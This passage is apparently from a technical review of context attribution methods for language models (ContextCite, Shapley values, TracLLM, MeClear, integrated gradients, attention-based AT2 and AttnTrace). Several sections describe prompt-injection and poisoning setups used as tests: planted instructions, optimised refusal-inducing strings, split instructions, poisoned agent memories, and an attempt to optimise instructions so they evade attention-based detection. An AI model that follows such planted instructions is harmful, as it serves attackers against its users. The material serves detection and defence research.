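Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried three uses for the scores. In the first, Llama-3-8B checked its own answers. The researchers gave it only the k highest-scoring sources, asked whether the answer followed from them, and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. They then measured how well this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 again meaning no better than guessing. Compared with giving the model the full context, the best choice of k improved the result by 5.0% on HotpotQA and 4.8% on Natural Questions. The results were still below 0.7 and 0.75 respectively, which means many wrong answers would pass the check.

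The second use was to answer the question again with only the top sources in the context. This raised the accuracy score by at most 3.1% on HotpotQA and 1.3% on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, keeping only the document with the highest-scoring sentence lowered accuracy by 1.3%, presumably because the questions need more than one document. According to the researchers, a model sometimes finds the right passages but misreads them because of the surrounding text, and pruning can fix that. It can't help a model that relied on the wrong passages, since it keeps the sources that led to the original answer.

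The third use was to find planted instructions. The paper reports that ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, but the rate varied by attack. It was 90% for 20 handwritten instructions hidden in Wikipedia articles, 85% for 22 strings of optimised characters that made Phi-3-mini refuse to write a summary, and 99% (90 of 91) for an optimised attack on Llama-3-8B. The overall figure is above 95% largely because the last attack supplied two-thirds of the cases.

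Planted instructions are also a favourable test, because a successful one usually controls the whole response and sits in a single place in the text. In one of the failures, an article about a pool player contained an instruction to mention 10-ball, a variety of pool. The model added a false claim about 10-ball to an otherwise ordinary answer. The instruction ranked in the top three but not first, because genuine sentences accounted for most of the response. Attributing just the phrase about 10-ball might have ranked the instruction first, but a user would have needed to suspect that phrase already.

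### Newer models and longer contexts

Trinh and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with Llama-3-8B and two Qwen3 models. The table gives ContextCite's linear datamodeling scores, with those of AttriBoT, the faster approximation of leave-one-out, in parentheses.

| Model | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.97 (0.88) | 0.87 (0.76) | 0.94 (0.85) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 (0.94) | 0.87 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.87) |
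| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 (0.88) | 0.77 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.84) |

ContextCite scores higher every time, although its lead on the largest model is only 0.01 or 0.02. The metric also favours ContextCite, which fits its weights to predict the effects of random deletions, because the metric measures how accurate those predictions are.

For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, deleting ContextCite's top source lowered the log-probability by 45 on average, compared with 92 for AttriBoT's. So ContextCite's scores predicted random deletions slightly better but were much worse at finding the one source that mattered most in the full context. The top-1 drop matters more to an operator who plans to delete a single passage. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite had the larger drop, 42 compared with 23. Exact leave-one-out always picks the source whose deletion lowers the log-probability most, so this gap must come from AttriBoT's approximations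 or from differences in how the study ran the two methods.

Trinh and colleagues also measured accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, each with six passages chosen for their relevance. For Qwen3-32B, keeping only the passage ContextCite ranked highest preserved 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context, but removing it lost only 7% of the gain. We would expect this if the other five passages covered much of the same material.

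*TracLLM* (2025), which introduced a method for long contexts, reports that ContextCite was "sub-optimal" at tracing outputs to their sources in such contexts. TracLLM replaces the random deletions with a guided search that narrows down the candidates. On the cybersecurity questions, the passage it ranked highest preserved 86% of the gain for Qwen3-32B, and removing that passage lost 25%.

Computation becomes a problem too, since every run must process about half of the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 runs are 32 times as demanding as generating the response. This estimate is probably too high for long responses, because scoring finished text is faster than writing it, and the runs can happen in parallel. But for an agent with a long history, most of the computation goes into processing the context, and there may be many actions to explain. *Tokengeist* (2026), which applies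 ContextCite to agents' conversations, reports 64 runs over the conversation for each attribution, compared with one for methods that use the model's attention.

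## Dividing credit among passages that overlap or depend on each other

Documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out, so duplicates like notes A and B are common. Random deletion gives each copy some credit, but with three or more copies the credits add up to less than the copies' combined effect. Shapley values always add up to the total effect of all the passages. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In context attribution, the members are passages, and the winnings are the rise in the output's log-probability or logit.

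### Averaging over every order

The Shapley method adds the sources one at a time to an empty context and credits each with the resulting change in the output. A source's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The three notes can be added in six orders. The credits below are in logits.

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | −1 |
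| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Whichever of A and B is added first gets the full credit of 4. The averages add up to 3, the difference between the logit with all three notes (1) and the logit with none (−2).

A formula gives the same result without listing the orders. Let v(S) be the chosen measure of the output when the context contains the set S, in this case the logit of f(S). For d sources, the Shapley value of source i is

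φ(i) = sum over every S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i. For note A, the empty set has weight 1/3, B alone and C alone have 1/6 each, and B and C together have 1/3. A's value is therefore 4/3 + 0 + 4/6 + 0 = 2.

Four properties single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total change between the empty and the full context.
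- Symmetry: two sources with the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- Dummy: a source that never changes the output gets 0.
- Additivity: if one measure of the output is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Shapley values are the only rule with all four properties. Leave-one-out has the last three but not efficiency, and so does averaging a source's effect over equally likely subsets, which is what ContextCite estimates. The case for preferring Shapley values therefore depends on whether the scores need to add up to the total.

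Additivity lets an analyst score each sentence of a response separately and add the results, because the response's log-probability is the sum of its sentences' log-probabilities. Logits don't add this way. Shapley values have all four properties however the documents interact. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write that the axioms generally fail for retrieved documents because the effect of a set of documents isn't the sum of their separate effects, but additivity is about adding two measures of the output, not two documents.

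### Copies and combinations

Suppose that a group of notes together raises the logit by 4. The table shows the score of each note in the group.

| Group | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Average over random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Three copies | 0 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Ten copies | 0 | 0.4 | 0.008 |
| Two unrelated notes, each adding 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two notes that work only together | 4 | 2 | 2 |

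With three copies, each is added first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 4/3. The averages over random subsets add up to 3 instead of 4. For the two notes that work only together, leave-one-out gives a total of 8 because removing either one eliminates the whole effect. Their Shapley values are 2 each because only the second one added changes the output.

All the groups of two have the same Shapley values, so these have the same ambiguity as ContextCite's weights. Leave-one-out resolves it, since its scores differ for the three groups. An analyst can also measure the interaction between two sources directly:

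v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

This is −4 for the copies, 0 for the unrelated notes and 4 for the notes that work only together. The slides *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) suggest using Shapley interactions, which average such differences over many contexts. But a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, so it makes sense to test only the passages that already have high scores.

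### What an equal share means

Like A's weight in ContextCite's formula, A's Shapley share of 2 doesn't predict the result of adding or deleting A. Symmetry has a causal basis, since A and B have the same effect in every combination, but efficiency is an accounting rule that makes the shares add up to the total. The Shapley value and the average over random subsets are both averages of real causal effects, yet for three copies they give each copy 4/3 and 1, respectively. Nothing about the model makes one of them correct, so I think the equal division of a fixed total is best seen as a convention.

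The convention is most useful when there is something to divide. *MaxShapley* (2025), for example, uses it to divide credit for an AI search engine's answer among the providers whose pages contribute to it. But the result depends on what counts as one source. If two publishers state the same fact and the total credit is 4, each gets 2. If one of them posts the fact twice, the credit is split among three copies and that publisher gets 8/3. Similarly, when two publishers' passages work only together, one publisher can raise its share from 2 to 8/3 by dividing its passage into two parts that are both necessary.

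Merging has the opposite effect on individual scores. If we treat A and B as one source, that source scores 4. If the assistant instead has ten copies of A, each scores 0.4, and note C's score of −1 is the largest in absolute value. An operator who looked only at the largest scores would then miss the reason for the recommendation.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses similarity between documents to reduce the number of evaluations, and reports that standard approximations do poorly because they ignore overlap in the text. It also finds that equal credit for every document differs from the Shapley values by more than 150% on average. However, grouping similar documents requires deciding which ones mean the same thing, a decision that Shapley values were supposed to avoid.

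### Estimating the values

Exact Shapley values require the output's probability for every subset of the sources, so analysts usually estimate them by permutation sampling. They draw L random orders of the d sources, add the sources one by one in each order, and average each source's credit across the orders. Each order takes about d runs of the model.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, a study of agents' memories, give an error bound for a measure v that lies between 0 and 1, such as a plain probability. The chance that any of the d estimates is wrong by ε or more is at most

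2d × exp(−Lε²/2)

By this bound, about 6,600 orders, or 650,000 runs, are enough to estimate the scores of 98 sentences to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. That is a worst case, and far fewer may be enough in practice. The bound doesn't apply to logits or log-probabilities, which have no fixed range.

Nematov and colleagues compared estimates with exact values on questions with ten documents each, which have only 1,024 subsets. With 32 to 100 runs, Kernel SHAP was the most accurate method. It fits a linear formula, as ContextCite does, but gives more weight to very small and very large subsets. ContextCite was nearly as accurate, and both were more accurate than a form of permutation sampling.

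The researchers then looked for the two to five documents whose joint removal would most reduce the response's log-probability. On Natural Questions, exact Shapley values found 70% to 80% of these documents, depending on the model and the number removed. Leave-one-out found 52% to 62%. ContextCite found 73% to 82% with 100 runs, so it did about as well as the exact method with a tenth of the runs. The exact method evaluates every subset, which is enough to identify the right documents, but averaging the results loses some of that information.

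They also wrote questions about fictional places and people to test how documents interact. For one question, two documents describe the same traditional greeting in different words. Whichever document came first got the higher score, which the researchers call position bias. But the model wrote a new answer for each order, and each time its wording followed the first document. Since the score measures the probability of the answer's exact wording, the first document may have deserved the higher score.

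Another question was about the salary of a planet's most popular actor. One document named the actor and another gave her salary. Every method gave more credit to the salary document, and the researchers concluded that the methods undervalue the first document. I am less sure, because the salary document also names the actor and describes her as one of the highest earners, so the model could probably have produced much of the answer from it alone.

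Other methods save computation by replacing v with something simpler. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores each context token with a numerical representation of the text before it. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored entries whose preceding text is most similar to the text before that token. In the paper's experiments, a set of stored tokens has a value of 1 if its closest match is the same as the response token, and 0 otherwise. Exact Shapley values for this rule can be computed quickly, but they measure how much each stored token contributes to the result of a lookup, not to the language model's output.

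Their method chose the same passage as human annotators in 91% to 93% of cases on one dataset and 82% to 85% on another. This comparison mostly tests corroborative attribution. On news summaries, the researchers deleted the top-scoring sentences and measured how much the response's log-probability fell. With Llama-3-8B, it fell by 1.01 for their method, 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 runs, and 0.88 for ContextCite with 8 runs.

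*MaxShapley* rates each source once on how well it supports each key point of the answer, then computes Shapley values from those ratings. It uses less than 6% of the tokens a brute-force calculation needs. But the ratings measure support, so they can't show whether the model used a source.

### Searching a long context in groups

With permutation sampling, a longer context means more runs and more text in each run, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. *TracLLM* avoids most of this by scoring groups of passages. To find K passages (five by default), it works as follows:

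1. Divide the context into halves, quarters and so on until there are more than K groups.
2. Estimate a Shapley value for each group, treating it as a single source.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Halve the remaining groups and repeat steps 2 and 3 until each contains one passage.

The search scores at most 2K groups at once, so the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of passages. Liu and colleagues' faster leave-one-out method also searches in groups, but it can discard both copies of a fact if they are in different groups, whereas Shapley values give credit to both groups.

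The paper proves that the search finds every relevant passage in two situations: when any one of them is enough to produce the output, and when all of them are necessary. In both, a group scores above 0 if it contains a relevant passage and 0 otherwise, because a group without one never changes the output. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and at most K relevant passages. It doesn't cover contexts in which one passage counteracts another.

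In its experiments, TracLLM calculates Shapley values by averaging only the highest 20% of a group's credits. This reduces how much copies dilute each other's scores. With up to five copies of a note that adds 4, each copy comes before the others in at least a fifth of the orders, so it scores the full 4. With ten copies, each scores 2 instead of 0.4. The scores no longer add up to the total, but that doesn't matter to someone looking for passages to inspect. More seriously, a passage that usually makes the output less likely could get a positive score because of a few unusual orders. On one set of poisoned documents, the change raised both precision and recall from 0.78 to 0.90. The final score is the highest of three: this modified Shapley value, a leave-one-out score, and the output's probability with the passage alone.

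In the main test, the researchers inserted a malicious instruction five times at random places in a long document. They divided the document into 100-word passages and counted how many of the five top-ranked passages contained any part of the instruction. The MuSiQue documents average about 11,000 words and the NarrativeQA documents about 18,000. The model was Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Precision, MuSiQue | Seconds | Precision, NarrativeQA | Seconds |
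|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.21 | 464 |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 0.72 | 411 | 0.78 | 648 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.68 | 456 | 0.71 | 1,043 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 | 0.93 | 4,280 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.95 | 5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.96 | 645 |

TracLLM was about as accurate as Shapley values estimated from 20 orderings of the passages, and took between a seventh and a quarter of the time. But testing each passage alone was about a hundred times faster and just as accurate, because any one copy of the instruction was enough to produce the malicious answer.

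The search has a clearer advantage in harder cases. With only one copy of the instruction, it found 93% of the malicious passages, compared with 84% for testing each passage alone. Another attack needed two texts, one giving Bob's favourite phrase and the other telling the model to output it. The search found 95% of these texts, compared with 14% for testing each passage alone. It would be reasonable to test each passage alone first, since this takes only seconds, and run the full search if removing the top passages doesn't change the output.

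The method also worked on poisoned agent memories. In the test, a healthcare agent had 50 stored experiences, three of them malicious. Across five versions of the attack, the search found 98% to 100% of the malicious ones.

### Duplicate memories that cause errors

Yang and colleagues use Shapley values to find memories that lead an agent to answer incorrectly. Their v is the agent's expected score for correctness, from 0 to 1, so a harmful memory has a negative Shapley value. Their main theorem concerns two memories that can substitute for each other, so that v falls by Δ if either is present and no further if both are. Each memory then has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of −Δ/2, by the same reasoning as for notes A and B but with the sign reversed. If there are r such memories, each has a Shapley value of −Δ/r.

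MeClear estimates each memory's Shapley value from 16 random orderings of the memories and flags every memory that scores below −0.05. It removes the lowest-scoring one from the context, then the lowest two, and so on, checking each time whether the agent answers correctly. It keeps the removal that improves the answer most, or the smallest such removal if several tie. The removed memories stay in storage because a memory that is harmful for one question may be useful for another.

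Because its threshold is fixed, MeClear can miss passages that have many copies. Even if twenty copies together reduce v from 1 to 0, each scores only −0.05, and MeClear would flag none of them.

The researchers tested MeClear on memories built from ten long dialogues in LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversational memory. The memory software retrieved five records for each question. The researchers then injected false records and kept only the cases that fitted one of three patterns:

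- In 375 cases, a single false record made the agent answer incorrectly.
- In 285 cases, there were two false records and either was enough to cause the error.
- In 85 cases, there were two false records and both were necessary.

This produced 745 cases with 1,115 injected records. MeClear's recall was 85.9%, meaning that it ranked that share of the injected records at the top (first if there was one, in the first two if there were two). Leave-one-out managed 38.3%. After MeClear removed the memories it had selected, the agent answered correctly in both of two trials in 82.3% of cases, compared with 56.8% for leave-one-out, a gain of 25.5 percentage points. (The paper's breakdown by pattern implies slightly lower overall figures for MeClear, about 84% recall and 82% recovery.)

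Roughly nine-tenths of this gain comes from the cases with duplicates, where either of two records could cause the error. In those cases, MeClear restored the correct answer 68.4% of the time and leave-one-out 6.3%. With a single false record, the figures were 89.6% and 87.2%. Duplicates make up 38% of the cases only because of how the researchers built the test. In a memory store with few harmful duplicates, MeClear might have little advantage over leave-one-out.

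The Shapley calculation itself may not have mattered either. ContextCite, with 32 random deletions, restored the correct answer in 81.5% of cases, and its differences from MeClear were within the margin of error on all four metrics. Both methods test memories in many combinations, which is probably what matters. The contexts were also small enough to compute Shapley values exactly, since five retrieved records and two injected ones have at most 128 subsets. Using 16 orders can already require evaluating up to 80 of them.

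MeClear's estimates can be rough. In one example, the question was when John visited Italy, and the correct answer was December 2023. The researchers injected two paraphrases of a false record that gave January. Adding one or both reduced the correctness score from 1 to 0.5, so the theorem's model would give each a Shapley value of −0.25. MeClear estimated −0.094 and −0.219. Sampling error may explain part of the difference. The order of the records may also matter, because in some orders the false record is added before the evidence for the correct answer, when the agent would be wrong anyway. Leave-one-out flagged neither record, but both of MeClear's estimates were still below the threshold, and removing the two records restored the correct answer.

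The injected records are probably easier to find than ordinary memory errors. The test included only questions that the agent reliably answered correctly with its original memories, and only 1,178 of the 7,986 proposed injections had the required effect. Every case therefore has one or two known causes, and removing them fixes the answer. Real errors may involve several records that each have a small effect, or a missing record that no deletion can restore. The 85.9% doesn't measure how often MeClear would find the cause of such errors.

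A score based on correctness also requires someone to know the right answer, which limits the method mostly to testing and investigating known mistakes. It can't detect a memory that changes one wrong answer, or one acceptable answer, into another. The chair recommendation has no correct answer. An analyst could replace correctness with the probability of recommending the chair, but a negative score would then mean only that a note made the recommendation less likely. Note C had this effect, and it may have been good advice.

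## Reading influence from gradients, attention and internal activations

The methods so far change the context and rerun the model, often dozens or hundreds of times. But a single run produces intermediate results, some of which link particular words of the output to particular words of the context. Estimating influence from these results can take seconds instead of minutes, but it usually requires access to the model's internals, and the estimate can differ from the effect an ablation would measure.

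### Gradients

A model converts each token to an embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Unlike words, these numbers can change by tiny amounts, so the model's output has a gradient with respect to them. For each number, the gradient gives the rate at which the target output's log-probability (or logit) would change if that number increased slightly. The software runs the model forwards on the context and the response, and then a backward pass through the same calculations gives the rates for all the tokens at once.

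The analyst then reduces each token's list of rates to one score. The gradient norm is the size of the list, for instance the sum of the absolute values. A large norm means the output is sensitive to the token, but the norm is never negative, so the analyst can't tell from it whether the token made the output more or less likely. Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products. This estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the rates stayed the same as it shrank. It takes little compute to calculate, approximates a leave-one-out score and can be negative.

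A passage's score is usually the sum of its tokens' scores. Summing suits gradient times input because positive and negative effects cancel. Norms are never negative, so their sum grows with passage length, and a hundred irrelevant tokens with a norm of 0.01 each outrank a passage of five important tokens with a norm of 0.1 each. Averaging removes the advantage of length but dilutes important tokens in long passages. If five of a hundred tokens have a norm of 0.1 and the rest 0.01, the average is only 0.0145.

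In the three-note example, suppose that each note has a dial from 0 to 1 that scales all its embeddings, and that the logit of recommending the chair is

logit = −2 + 4·min(1, a + b) − c

where a, b and c are the settings for notes A, B and C. With every dial at 0 or 1, the formula gives the eight logits in the original table. With all three at 1, turning A's dial down slightly changes nothing, because a + b is still above 1. The rates are therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. Since each dial scales a whole note, these are also the notes' gradient-times-input scores, and they match the leave-one-out scores exactly. The gradient norm loses the minus sign as well, so it ranks the one note against the chair as the most important.

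Researchers call this problem saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as the flattening of a model's output around the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although only x could have produced the rise. Notes A and B are the same case, with a + b in place of x.

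### Integrated gradients

To get around saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues measure the gradient at many points between a baseline, which represents the absence of any input, and the actual input. For feature i, with actual value xᵢ and baseline value x′ᵢ, the integrated gradient is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

where F is the output. For the chair, the baseline has all three dials at 0, and they rise together. Until they reach 0.5, A and B each raise the logit at a rate of 4. After that neither has any effect, so each has an average rate of 2. C's rate is −1 throughout. The scores of 2, 2 and −1 are the same as the Shapley values. Like Shapley values, integrated gradients always add up to the total change in the output, a property called completeness.

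The two methods can disagree because Shapley values switch on one note at a time, while integrated gradients increase all the notes together. For example, the output might be the smaller of two numbers, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller all along the line. Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They claimed that the straight line is the only route that always treats interchangeable features alike. However, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proposes other sets of axioms that single out the method.

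The scores also depend on the baseline. If the analyst starts from a context that contains B, then a + b is already at least 1, and A scores 0 instead of 2. Both scores are correct. The score of 2 compares the recommendation with what the assistant would do without any notes, and the score of 0 compares it with what the assistant would do with B alone.

For images, a common baseline is a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest all-zero embeddings. A partly darkened photograph is still a photograph, but half of an embedding is generally not the embedding of any word, so the model may never have processed anything like it in training. The researchers raise a similar worry about Shapley values, which combine parts of the actual input with parts of the baseline. With text, this problem affects integrated gradients more than Shapley values, because a context with some passages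 deleted is still made of ordinary words.

This can affect the scores even when the model's behaviour on real text stays the same. Suppose we replace b with b² in the formula for the chair. The eight logits don't change, because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1, so adding or deleting notes would not reveal the difference. But A's integrated gradient is now 2.47 and B's is 1.53. An operator might conclude that A mattered more, but the gap comes entirely from how the model responds to half-strength notes, which it will never encounter.

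### From the words of an answer to documents

A response usually contains many words that would appear whatever the documents said. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, a method that excludes those words before it uses gradients.

1. At each position in the answer, compute the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the documents. Measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical.
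2. Keep the tokens with unusually high divergence, for example those more than one standard deviation above the answer's average.
3. For each of these, find the token that the model would have preferred without the documents.
4. Compute the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' probabilities, and take its norm for every token in the documents.
5. Keep the highest-scoring document tokens (the top three or the top 5%) and cite the documents that contain them.

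In the paper's example, the model writes "smaller" where it would have written "PC" without the documents, and the gradient traces this change to the word "few" in the first document.

In the chair example, the first step works well. Removing all three notes lowers the probability of a recommendation from 0.731 to 0.119, a divergence of about 1.0, so MIRAGE would flag the recommendation as dependent on the context. Duplicates don't cause a problem here because this step removes A and B together. But the gradient step uses the full context, where A and B have gradients of zero, so MIRAGE would cite C. A real model's gradients are rarely exactly zero, so A and B might still get some credit. The method allows other ways of scoring the document tokens in step 4, and one that handles saturation would help.

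Qi and colleagues first compared MIRAGE with human judgements on 1,144 examples in five languages. It agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time with the step 2 threshold tuned on 142 labelled examples, and 83.4% with the automatic threshold. An 11-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether one text supports another reached 84.2% with everything translated into English, but only 68.0% without translation.

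The next test used longer answers to questions from a Reddit forum. For Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, MIRAGE's citations scored 45.6 out of 100 on a measure combining precision and recall, compared with 30.6 for citations the model wrote itself. For Llama 2, MIRAGE raised the score only from 26.0 to 27.6, and precision fell from 37.9 to 26.2.

These results mostly measure corroboration, since the annotators, and in the second test the same 11-billion-parameter model, judged whether each document supported the answer. One disagreement between the methods is more relevant to causation. Asked how a library book's bar code sets off an alarm, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. A retrieved document about home security said that a code can stop the siren after a false alarm. Zephyr's own citation and the 11-billion-parameter judge both pointed to that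 document, but MIRAGE cited nothing. The researchers count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the claim. The document may still have caused the claim, though, because Zephyr could have misread it. Deleting the document and rescoring the sentence would test this directly.

### What attention weights show

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has many attention heads in each layer. When it processes a token, each head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A weight therefore shows how much a head draws on a position, but not what information it takes or whether later layers use it. In the higher layers, a position also holds information that earlier layers collected from elsewhere in the text. Since weights are never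 negative, note C's weight could be as high as note A's even though the two notes had opposite effects.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), attention weights did little to explain why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received on average 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way.

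In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention isn't an explanation, for two reasons that Wiegreffe and Pinter summarise in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). First, attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, although those two correlated well with each other. Second, one could replace a trained model's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. They argued that if different weights lead to the same output, the original weights can't explain it.

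Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the second argument. The parts of a model that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest, so replacing the weights by hand breaks the model under study. Alternative weights are also easy to find when a movie review averages 179 words, each with its own weight, and the output is a single number. Finally, people who use attention to explain a model's output claim to have one explanation, which doesn't rule out others.

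They also found that giving every word equal weight barely reduced accuracy on two news datasets (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so those datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions. On the other datasets, they put the trained weights into a simpler model that processes each word separately. For predicting diabetes from hospital records, the simpler model scored 0.753 with the trained weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a second model, trained to make the same predictions with different attention. The trained weights therefore carry information about which words matter, though on one dataset, about anaemia, the second model's weights did just as well.

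However, Wiegreffe and Pinter found the first argument convincing. This is the relevant argument for context attribution because it concerns whether attention predicts the effect of removing text. But a weak correlation with leave-one-out doesn't always mean that attention is wrong. A model may well attend to both A and B, even though leave-one-out scores each at 0. The models in this dispute were also small recurrent networks with one layer of attention. A current model with 8 billion parameters can have about a thousand heads, which are unlikely to be equally informative.

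Some researchers combine attention with gradients. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found in a 2019 experiment that multiplying each attention weight by its gradient ranked words better than using the weight alone. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduced Grad-ELLM, a method of this type for models that generate text, which repeats the calculation for each output token.

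### Learning which heads to use

In ContextCite's tests, average attention did nearly as well as random deletion for one model and badly for another. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suspected that averaging hid the useful heads. In their example, the question is how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was, and the context is a football report. One head in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini attended to 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. The plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

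The AT2 method learns a coefficient for each attention head. To score a source, it multiplies each head's attention from the response to that source by the head's coefficient, then adds up the results. To learn the coefficients, the researchers hid a random half of the context 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and recorded the logit of the response each time. They then adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with the logit. The formula is linear, like ContextCite's, but AT2 uses the same coefficients for every new context.

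AT2 beat both average attention and the gradient norm on four datasets of questions and summaries, with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. It performed about as well as surrogates that were fitted to each example separately using many deletions. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 also worked on a reasoning model, where the sources included the model's own intermediate thoughts.

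Once trained, AT2 computes an attribution in less than half the time of one forward run. Training takes about 64,000 runs, so it takes roughly 2,000 attributions before AT2 uses less compute overall than fitting a surrogate from 32 deletions each time. Training it is therefore worthwhile for a company that monitors one model, but not for someone investigating a single incident.

AT2 can't do better in the chair example than the surrogates it is trained to imitate. At best it would score the notes 2, 2 and −1. It could give C a negative score only if some heads attend mainly to reasons against an answer, so that training could give those heads negative coefficients.

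### When copies share the attention

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) identifies two other problems with average attention. One is that attention concentrates on a few tokens in each passage, often punctuation such as full stops, where the researchers suspect the model gathers information about the whole sentence. AttnTrace therefore averages attention over only the five tokens that receive the most in each passage.

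The other problem, attention dispersion, is a form of the duplicate problem. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so copies of a passage split the attention between them. Suppose a relevant passage gets 50% of one head's attention, as much as everything else combined. With ten copies in the context, each would get about 9%. If another head gives 20% of its attention to an irrelevant passage, that passage would then outrank each copy in the average across heads. To reduce this effect, AttnTrace scores 30 random selections of 40% of the passages and averages the results, so that fewer copies split the attention in each selection. It deletes passages only to measure how attention changes, not whether the output becomes less likely.

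The table shows precision for the five highest-ranked passages, with Llama-3.1-8B. The MuSiQue test is the one used for *TracLLM*, with a malicious instruction inserted five times in a long document. For HotpotQA, the database contained five planted false documents for each question, and the system retrieved 50 documents from it.

| Method | MuSiQue | Seconds | HotpotQA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
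| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Random selection would have a precision of about 0.05 on MuSiQue, so the gradient was nearly useless there. The researchers attribute this to noise, which gets worse in long contexts. Saturation probably contributes too, since leave-one-out also did badly on this test, where no single copy of the instruction is necessary. AT2 did worse than plain average attention on HotpotQA, which suggests that its coefficients don't always generalize to new kinds of text.

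AttnTrace also found passages that work only in combination. When two planted texts were both necessary, its top five passages included 98% of them in one test, the same as TracLLM, and 99% in another, where TracLLM's included 91%. It was also about 16 to 18 times faster than TracLLM. When instructions were split into four fragments, AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the fragments in its top five passages and 88% to 98% in its top ten.

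An attacker who knows about AttnTrace might try to write an instruction that attracts little attention. The researchers tested this by optimising extra text at the beginning or end of the instruction. The instructions still worked at least 94% of the time, but AttnTrace ranked them first in every successful attack. The researchers couldn't reduce the attention to the level of genuine passages without losing the effect on the output.

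### Comparing all the possible next words

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, return to deleting one sentence at a time. Leave-one-out uses only the probability of the tokens in the response, whereas their method, ARC-JSD, compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position, with and without the sentence, and adds up the differences. It measures each difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the KL divergences of the two sets of probabilities from their average.

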